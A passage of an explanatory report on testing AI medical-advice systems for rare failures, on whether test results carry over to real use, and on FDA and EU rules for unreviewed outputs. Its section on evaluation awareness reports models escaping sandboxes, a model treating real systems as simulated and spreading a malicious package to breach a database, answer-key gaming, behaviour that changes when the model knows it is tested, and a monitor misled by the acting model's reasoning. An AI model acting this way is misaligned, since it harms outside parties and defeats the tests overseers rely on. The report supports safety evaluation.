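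Failures also cluster by topic or type of patient, and an average can hide this. Suppose that 0.5% of messages come from patients on a particular blood thinner, and that the system gives dangerous advice in reply to 2% of those messages and makes no other errors. Its overall error rate is one in 10,000, which the clinic may regard as acceptable, but the rate for these patients is one in 50.

A clean test on a random sample of 30,000 messages wouldn't show that failures are rare in this group, because only about 150 of the messages would come from it, and 150 clean cases rule out only failure rates above 2%. To show a rate below one in 10,000 for the group, the clinic would need 30,000 clean cases from it, which would mean sampling about six million messages. The clinic could instead collect the group's messages deliberately, but only if somebody suspects the group is at risk. Checking twenty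 such groups would take 600,000 clean cases, and about twice that for 95% confidence that none of the twenty passed by luck despite a higher failure rate.

Clustering also affects when harm occurs after launch. If a manufacturer recalls a tablet and 300 patients ask about it on the same day, one fault can produce 300 dangerous replies. The yearly average of 12 might then reflect many years with no dangerous replies and one week with hundreds.

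### Testing for extremely rare failures

Aircraft and nuclear engineers met these limits long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) is about flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, one copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

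Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and those that remain cause failures less and less often. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command-and-control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the system's average time to failure at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

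Driverless cars pose the same problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure formula, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

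Cars that have some fatal crashes need far more test miles. If their true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, testers would need about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't establish safety in terms of deaths. The same comparison for all reported crashes, which are much more frequent, takes 65 million miles and about three years.

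The clinic must make this kind of comparison if it requires unreviewed replies to do less harm than reviewed ones. In the earlier example, 0.3% of replies were seriously wrong with a doctor's review. If a new system's true rate without review is 0.24%, the formula used for the cars shows that the test needs about 41,000 cases, compared with 1,000 for a system that makes no errors during the test. The 41,000 figure assumes that the 0.3% is known exactly. A real clinic would have to measure that rate too, which would take more cases.

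Still, the clinic has a much easier task than the aircraft maker or the car maker. It is trying to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 rather than one in a billion, and a computer can generate replies much faster than patients write messages. Butler and Finelli allowed for such cases. A system that receives one input a month, but can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, could meet their one-in-a-billion standard after 16 days of testing. They added that testers must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

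So these papers show that whether tests can bound the failure rate low enough depends on how rare the failure has to be. Littlewood and Strigini cited guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Later readers took such numbers as a universal limit, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini objected that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing.

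### Evidence from outside the test

Test results are not the only evidence about a system. The maker knows how it built the product and how earlier versions behaved, and it may be able to prove that some failures can't happen. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much such knowledge adds to test results. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in. In the simplest version of their model, prior belief counts as extra failure-free running. A clinic with good reason to hold a belief equivalent to 20,000 clean cases would need only 10,000 more to reach 30,000.

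It is hard to find a good reason to believe, before testing, that a system will rarely fail. In one example, an observer wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. The observer must almost believe the million-hour figure before the test begins, because the test adds very little evidence.

A maker's record of earlier successes doesn't justify such a belief either. If all *n* previous products met the standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if it uses a new foundation model.

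The clinic could also send each message to two models from different companies and release a reply only if they agree. If each model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 messages, and their errors are independent, both will err on the same message only once in a million. But experiments have failed to find such independence between programs. Butler and Finelli describe one in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

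Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Language models trained on much of the same text probably share many of these weak spots. The clinic could measure how often its two models err together, but it would need three million messages without a joint error to show that this happens less than once in a million messages.

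Formal proof can rule out some failures altogether, because a proof about a program covers every input, including those no tester tried. Nobody can write a complete specification of good medical advice for a language model to satisfy, but engineers can put a small conventional program around the model and prove properties of that program. For example, it might block any reply that recommends more than the maximum dose of a drug. This follows Littlewood and Strigini's advice to keep safety-critical functions in separate, simple parts, and UpDoc's fixed protocol seems to apply the same idea.

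Such a proof holds only if its description of the world is accurate. If the drug table contains a wrong maximum, or the program fails to recognise a dose that the model has written in words, the dangerous reply gets through. A dose limit also doesn't stop the system from telling a patient with a heart attack to go back to bed. The clinic can rely on the proof for the kinds of error the program blocks, but it still depends on testing for every other kind. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining different kinds of evidence would justify somewhat stronger claims but would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. That may be enough for a clinic that has 10,000 clean cases and needs 30,000.

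### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

Counting clean replies wastes information. Two messages may both have received a safe reply when the chance of a dangerous one was one in a billion for the first and one in fifty for the second. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these hidden differences to predict what will happen over many more queries than testers can try. Their method has five steps:

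1. Testers draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries that the model will receive in use.
2. For each query they estimate the "elicitation probability", the chance that a single reply shows the bad behaviour. They can sample many replies and count. If the behaviour is one particular sentence, they can instead compute its probability directly from the model.
3. They rank the queries by this probability and keep the ten highest.
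4. They convert each of the ten probabilities *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that are at least as risky. They fit a straight line through the points.
5. They extend the line to the share 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest query among *n*.

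The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and the line is straight for one of them, the Gumbel pattern. Jones and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect that pattern here and found that it often fitted their data.

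Suppose, for example, that the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of getting a dangerous reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. On a straight line it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in queries, so the riskiest query in 10,000 should have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. Testers who took one reply to each of their 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no dangerous replies.

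Testers can also use the line to forecast how many queries will exceed a chosen level of risk. They can combine this forecast with the probabilities they measured to estimate the chance that at least one of *n* replies will be bad. This chance can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous, because many small risks add up.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to sets of 10,000 to 90,000, using several Claude models. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous kind of error, and these occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical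 model.

A tenfold error is large for the clinic, because it is the difference between 12 dangerous replies a year and 120. The average error was even larger, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most of these tests concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which is often tiny. In a smaller test closer to real use, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error there was a factor of about 1.5.

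The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. If none of the 1,000 test messages comes from a patient on the blood thinner, the forecast leaves out the risk to those patients. The method also relies on ten queries to represent the whole tail, so a different sample can give a different forecast. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated more than about three orders of magnitude, because checking a larger forecast would take millions or billions of queries. They expect the line to continue beyond that range but haven't shown that it does, and their forecasts lack the kind of error margin that the rule of three provides.

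The amount of grading is another obstacle. A clinic that samples 100 replies to each of 1,000 messages has 100,000 replies to grade, more than three times the 30,000 that the rule of three requires to show a failure rate below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of replies needed with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful replies much more often, then weight each harmful reply to correct for the change. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times more likely from the altered model than from the original counts as one thousandth of a failure.

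With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a given query, whereas 500 clean replies from the original model would only rule out rates above 0.6%. Overall, their method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They tested it on small models that answer in a single turn. The method depends on an automated judge to recognise harm and needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a company that rents its foundation model may not have.

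Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen queries, and the forecasts were accurate. But the researchers had randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test set and a "deployment" set, so nearly every query in the deployment set had another version of the same request in the test set. This makes forecasting the risk easier than it would be for questions from new patients.

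*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly shifts testing effort towards unfinished replies that seem likely to end in failure, without changing the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that Jones's method forecasts its worst risks more accurately. Such training might suit a maker willing to design its product for testing.

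*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in models whose inner workings are hidden, using as few as 200 replies. The method starts with artificially generated prompts, moves in stages towards those that produce more extreme behaviour, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. The researchers tried it on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with behaviours such as extremely long replies. The probabilities apply to the artificial prompts, and the researchers warn against treating them as rates in real use. A clinic could use them to compare two models, but couldn't multiply them by 120,000 messages to estimate how many patients are at risk.

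## Whether test results carry over to real use

If the clinic has its 30,000 clean cases and its graders missed nothing, it can rule out a rate above one dangerous reply in 10,000, but only for the system and the kind of messages it tested. The result may not hold if the clinic launches a different product from the one it tested, if real messages differ from the test messages, if patients misunderstand replies that graders found clear, or if the model detects a test and behaves differently during it.

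### Testing the model instead of the product

Patients use the clinic's whole product, which combines a language model with written instructions, a retrieval step that fetches the patient's record, and a filter that blocks excessive doses. Any of these added parts can introduce errors. Suppose the model gives one dangerous reply in 10,000 when testers paste in the correct drug list. In use, the retrieval step fetches an outdated list for one message in 500, and one in 20 of the resulting replies is dangerous. That adds another dangerous reply in 10,000, which doubles the tested rate even though the model works exactly as it did in the test.

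The other parts of a product can also make it safer than its model alone. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that come with the released products. Anthropic later checked three of the incidents against those safeguards. The filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and a filter in its coding product, which checks each action before the model takes it, would have blocked two. The risk of such an attack through the released product is therefore lower than the bare model's behaviour suggests.

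Testing each part separately doesn't show how the parts work together. Anthropic also tested a language-model monitor that reads records of a model's work and flags reckless actions. It flagged only about 1% of the actions in the worst incident, but about 50% when the researchers removed the acting model's written reasoning from the record. That reasoning described the targets as simulated, which had led the monitor to classify the actions as permissible. A clinic that adds an AI checker to its drafting system could have a similar problem if the checker catches a wrong dose presented alone but passes it when a plausible explanation is included.

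The best remedy is to test the finished product with the same instructions, record system, filters and sampling settings that patients will get. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency proposed this in its August 2026 discussion paper, under which it would evaluate the final device as configured for real use and not the foundation model alone. Such a test measures the combined effect of all the parts, even if nobody understands how they interact. However, it covers only one configuration, so a second hospital with a different record system would need at least a test of its own retrieval step.

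### Test cases that differ from real ones

A system's error rate depends on the mix of messages it receives. Suppose it makes a dangerous error in 0.01% of simple messages and 0.2% of complicated ones. If 10% of the test messages are complicated, the test will show an error rate of about 0.03%. If 30% of real messages are complicated, patients will face a rate of about 0.07%.

The clinic's old messages are a good source of test cases because real patients wrote them. But those patients were writing to a doctor who might take a day to answer. Once replies arrive in seconds, patients may start writing at night, about more urgent problems, and in several short messages instead of one long one. The messages the system receives can therefore differ from the ones the clinic tested as soon as it launches.

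Testers also tend to choose cases with a known right answer, because those are easier to grade, but some real messages have no good answer. For example, a patient may ask for a new dose when the record lacks the kidney test needed to decide. The safe reply is to refuse and say why, but a model that handles answerable questions well may still invent an answer.

Anthropic's own testing had such a gap. Before the incidents, it had never tested its models on a security exercise that contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real, and that could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since built several tests around impossible tasks. In one set, on ordinary programming and data work, a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its closed environment. Claude Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none. Tests with only solvable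 tasks would not have shown this difference.

A model's training data may also include the test questions or close copies of them. This is called contamination, and it means the model can reproduce the answers without being able to handle new questions. Contamination is hard to rule out because developers of generative models typically can't know everything in their training data, as the FDA noted in 2024. A maker that builds on another company's foundation model usually knows even less.

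In the worst case, the model gives correct answers to all the questions it has already seen, so those questions test nothing. If it had seen 40% of the clinic's 30,000 cases, only the other 18,000 would count, and the upper limit on its rate of dangerous replies would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 6,000. In practice, nobody knows what share of the cases the model had seen.

A model may also learn to predict which answer a grader will accept. Anthropic found that in well under 1% of Mythos 5's training exercises, the model worked out one answer but gave another because that one was probably in the answer key. In those cases, the score measures how well the model predicts the answer key, which doesn't exist for a patient's message.

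Makers can guard against contamination by testing on held-out cases, which they keep away from everyone who trains or adjusts the system. Private messages that patients wrote after the foundation model's training ended are ideal. These messages stop being held out once engineers have studied the system's failures on them and fixed it, or if the foundation model's owner trains on the messages the clinic sends it. The clinic therefore needs a supply of new messages. Even these can't represent the questions that patients will start asking only after launch.

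### Users who change the result

Testers usually give a model a full description of a case, but a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention and how to act on the reply. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured the effect of this difference in a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Reuters summarises the main results in *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026).

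The researchers worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain. They asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong and what to do next. Some participants consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search or the National Health Service website.

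| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models without human participants | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group. They identified conditions less accurately than the models alone, by about 60 percentage points. Their accuracy in choosing the next step, which matters more to a patient, was about 12 points lower than the models', but the models alone chose the wrong step in nearly 44% of cases. A maker who reported only the models' 94.9% accuracy in identifying conditions would have given a misleading picture even before any patient was involved.

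The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three causes. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed. Small differences in wording led to very different answers. Replies often mixed good and bad advice, which participants struggled to tell apart. Reuters describes two participants who reported the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain. One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised going to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible" and was told to lie down in a darkened room, an error that a test using only the first wording would have missed.

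The trial doesn't provide a failure rate for a product launched today. Its participants acted out invented illnesses, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms better or worse. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. The researchers studied only about 30 conversations closely, so it is unclear which of the three causes matters most. But a gap of 60 points is too large for a maker to assume its own product has no such gap. The result also weakens the case for giving an imperfect system to the patient alone at night, because people with a chatbot made no better decisions in this trial than people with a search engine.

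Long conversations create a further problem because the system can move from giving information to directing treatment, even when each reply follows naturally from the one before. The dizzy patient might first ask what the new tablet does, then mention the dizziness, and ten messages later ask whether to skip tonight's dose. The FDA's discussion paper treats this shift as a change in risk. According to Eglovitch, the paper places software on two scales, one running from giving information to taking action and the other measuring how severe the consequences could be.

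A test made up of single questions can't detect a shift to directing treatment partway through a conversation. If the chance of this shift is 1% at each reply, it will happen in about 10% of ten-reply conversations. The chance may also grow as the conversation goes on, because the instructions meant to prevent the shift are further back in the text.

Anthropic measured a similar effect in its replays of the worst security incident. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, in 55% when one of its own turns came in between, and in 40% when three did. A cyberattack is very different from a chat with a patient, but a clinic that relies on an opening instruction never to advise on doses should check whether the system still follows it at the tenth reply.

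The remedy is a trial in which people like the eventual users hold whole conversations with the finished product, as the Oxford researchers recommend. Such trials can reveal common misunderstandings but are too small to establish how often rare errors occur. If all 1,298 participants had used the same system without a single dangerous result, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about 0.23%. Trials with people who are actually ill also need a clinician standing by, which may change how those people behave. Shadow deployment avoids the danger by not showing patients the outputs, so it can't reveal how patients would respond to them.

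### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It makes the clinic's test results less reliable only if the model also behaves differently when it detects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it classifies the situation as a test.

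Models' ability to tell tests from real use is well documented. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the record came from an evaluation. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than that developer's older ones. Needham and colleagues (2025) had found scores of up to 0.83 on a different set of records, and up to 0.95 for tasks in which a model uses tools.

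These scores probably overstate how often models detect tests in practice. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, because a model that can tell a test from real use when asked may never consider the question while working. The scores also depend partly on writing style. Every model tested rated records written by one Claude model as the most like real use. The real records came mostly from public chats and programming sessions, so they provide little evidence of whether a model could identify a test made of patients' messages.

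Models seem to distinguish tests from real use without being asked to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with scores above 0.7.

Developers report related figures in system cards, which they publish to describe a new model's testing. According to Li and colleagues, the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model's explicit mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice. These signs appeared in 43% of audit records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of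 the effect on behaviour. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the model would behave better or worse in real use than in the audit.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. A newer model may differ. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Claude models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern is real, testing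 Fable 5.2 with the benchmark announced would have underestimated its shortcut rate by a factor of almost five.

A model can also behave worse when it identifies its situation as a test, because it may treat its actions as harmless. In the Anthropic incidents, the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

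Anthropic doubts that this was an honest mistake. When it showed the evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of Mythos 5, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly recognised such evidence for only about 1% of its actions. More obvious signs that the systems were real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often but didn't change what it did. It abandoned its original route only when it saw an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task and that it had acted recklessly. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

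Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it on several models. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. The rates are hard to interpret because of this and because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models might be harmless outside simulations, or they might mistake a real system for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

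Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they were aware of being tested. More tests of the same kind won't settle this, since good results would fit both explanations.

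### What evaluation awareness means for ordinary errors

Most of the clinic's dangerous replies will probably be ordinary mistakes. If a model hasn't learned that a drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease, detecting that it is being tested won't help it avoid the mistake. Such errors should be about as common in real use as in testing, provided that the product and the messages are the same.

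Evaluation awareness is a bigger concern where the model could do the right thing but might not. It may read the whole record in a test and skim it in use, or claim to have checked an interaction it never looked up. The shortcuts in peralice's experiment are failures of this type. A clinic can look for them by checking whether the system opened the documents it cites, instead of grading only the final reply. The clinic also has an advantage over the security testers, because one real patient's message contains few signs of a test. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

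Tests are weaker evidence about rare but catastrophic misbehaviour by highly capable models. In March, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case for the safety of Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests of the model's intentions. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that tests before launch can't provide.

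METR reached a similar conclusion in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, mostly agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or to training meant to make the models behave well. If a model is safe because its capabilities are limited, its clean record is poor evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. They also found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

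Tests built from real conversations are the most practical remedy. In a method that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025, testers take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write another, so the model is responding to a message that somebody really sent. But Li and colleagues found that traces of the model that wrote the original conversation still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test, even after they had replaced its last nine messages. A new product also has no past conversations, so the clinic would have to start from exchanges between patients and doctors.

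This method can test only one reply at a time, because the patient's next message was a response to the old reply. It is also of limited use for systems that take actions. If the clinic's system could send prescriptions, testers would have to connect it to an imitation pharmacy, and the model might detect that the pharmacy was fake.

Testers can also run the same cases with and without a statement that they are a test, as peralice did. A large difference would be a clear warning, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, since the model might have recognised the test both times. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can go further. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during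 a test as it did with real users. A clinic that rents its model from another company usually can't do this. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the test.

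## Which outputs regulators let go unreviewed

A clinic can't decide alone that testing its drafting system replaces review by its doctors, however thorough the tests, because in the United States removing the doctor can change the software's legal status. A program that helps a doctor decide may fall outside medical device regulation. If it sends its advice straight to patients instead, it is normally a medical device, and its maker may have to get FDA authorization before selling it.

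### The independent-review criterion

In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued in January, explains how it interprets the exclusion. Software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
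2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion, independent review, by explaining in plain language how they developed and validated the software and what data they used. The output should also show the professional the relevant facts about the patient and point out any that are missing. For the dizzy patient, the clinic's system might display the latest kidney result, the guideline passage on dose changes, and a warning that the record contains no recent blood-pressure reading.

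The clinic's system might qualify for the exclusion if a doctor approves each draft. It can't qualify without the doctor, because the FDA regards software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device. The agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk patient software, but it probably wouldn't make that exception for advice on changing the dose of a blood-pressure drug. US law thus treats review by a professional as a partial substitute for premarket evidence, so a maker that removes the review should expect to supply the evidence.

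This arrangement is weak because the criterion depends on whether the software enables review, not on how many errors reviewers catch. Software can therefore avoid the FDA's premarket review even if reviewers miss most of its mistakes, as the doctors did in Biro's simulation.

It is also unclear how a language model could show the basis for its advice. It can cite a source for a recommendation, but that source may have had little influence on the recommendation, and citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. The FDA's guidance barely mentions AI, and law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't address generative products such as chatbots for clinicians.

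The January revision also relaxed the FDA's policy on software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer the doctor a list of options. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the FDA still thinks such software fails the third criterion and is choosing not to regulate it, a choice it could reverse. They also warn that software offering risk scores or likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated it.

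### Hurried doctors and patients

The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the independent-review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. For instance, the FDA does not intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from blood pressure, smoking history and similar facts, but it regulates the program as a device if it predicts such an event within the next 24 hours.

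This rule depends on the urgency of the decision, not the doctor's workload. A doctor with fifty drafts to approve may spend twenty seconds on each, even though no patient needs an answer within the hour. The clinic's system could qualify as software that a doctor has time to check even if the doctor never takes that time. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't defined when a decision counts as time-critical.

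The agency also argues that urgency makes automation bias worse. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from another law firm, objects that the only source the FDA cites for its concern about automation bias is a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. That criticism of the citation is fair, but the experiments with radiologists and with physicians trained in AI have since provided much better evidence that the bias exists. The evidence that urgency increases it is weaker. In the experiment on tissue images, time pressure did not make experts more likely to give up a correct judgement. The FDA's simpler argument, that people can't check something they have no time to read, doesn't depend on whether urgency increases the bias.

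Patients usually lack the knowledge to check the advice themselves. The dizzy patient could read the kidney result and the guideline passage and still not know whether the result means the guideline applies. Congress wrote the exclusion only for software that advises professionals, so a maker can't avoid regulation by explaining its advice to patients more clearly. The Oxford trial suggests that this limit is sensible, since participants struggled to tell the good parts of a chatbot's reply from the bad.

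### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or ignore an output, and stop the system. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context of use.

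Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to check each output before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for police and border authorities. Legislators could evidently have required output review for medical devices too, but they did not. A clinic might therefore comply with Article 14 by having a doctor read a sample of replies and allowing that doctor to switch the system off.

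Human involvement also has different legal effects under the two laws. In the United States, a professional's ability to review software's recommendations can help exempt the software from device regulation. In Europe, the maker of a high-risk system must provide for human oversight, but doing so doesn't exempt the system from any of the Act's other requirements, including those for accuracy, risk management and documentation.

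Under the Act's original timetable, these rules, including Article 14, would apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### A diagnosis with no doctor

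The clearest American precedent for releasing outputs without human review is IDx-DR, a non-generative system that the FDA authorised in April 2018. It examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Because it analyses images, it could not have qualified for the decision-support exclusion. It reached the market through a De Novo request, and the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* places it in Class II.

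Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's retinas and upload the pictures. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software then recommends seeing an eye specialist if it detects more than mild retinopathy, or another screening in 12 months if it does not. No specialist looks at the pictures before the patient gets the result.

The evidence came from a trial with 900 diabetic patients at ten primary care sites, the kind of place where the product would be used. A specialist reading centre independently graded more extensive photographs and scans of the same eyes, and researchers treated its grades as the right answers (the reference standard) when they checked the software's results. They decided in advance that the software had to detect at least 85% of the patients who had the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear at least 82.5% of those who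 did not (its specificity).

The American Academy of Ophthalmology reports that IDx-DR achieved 87.3% sensitivity and 89.5% specificity, and the University of Iowa (2018) reports that it exceeded every preset endpoint. It exceeded the sensitivity threshold only narrowly, and the published 95% confidence interval ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true sensitivity could be below the threshold.

These figures imply many more errors than the clinic could tolerate in its replies. If 200 of every 1,000 patients screened have the disease, the software will miss about 25 of them and send about 84 healthy patients to a specialist, so about 11% of its results will be wrong. In the clinic's invented figures, no more than 0.3% of unreviewed replies could be seriously wrong.

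An 11% error rate can be acceptable in retinopathy screening because most of the errors do limited harm. A healthy patient who gets a referral loses an afternoon, and the specialist corrects the mistake. A patient whose disease the software misses should be screened again a year later. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, but some of these patients will lose sight that earlier treatment would have saved. Many patients would otherwise have had no eye examination that year. The FDA did not need evidence that failures were extremely rare, so a trial of 900 people was large enough.

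### What a generative system lacks

Four features made it reasonable to release IDx-DR's results without review, and the clinic's drafting system has none of them by default:

| | IDx-DR | The clinic's drafting system |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this patient have more than mild retinopathy? | Whatever a patient writes |
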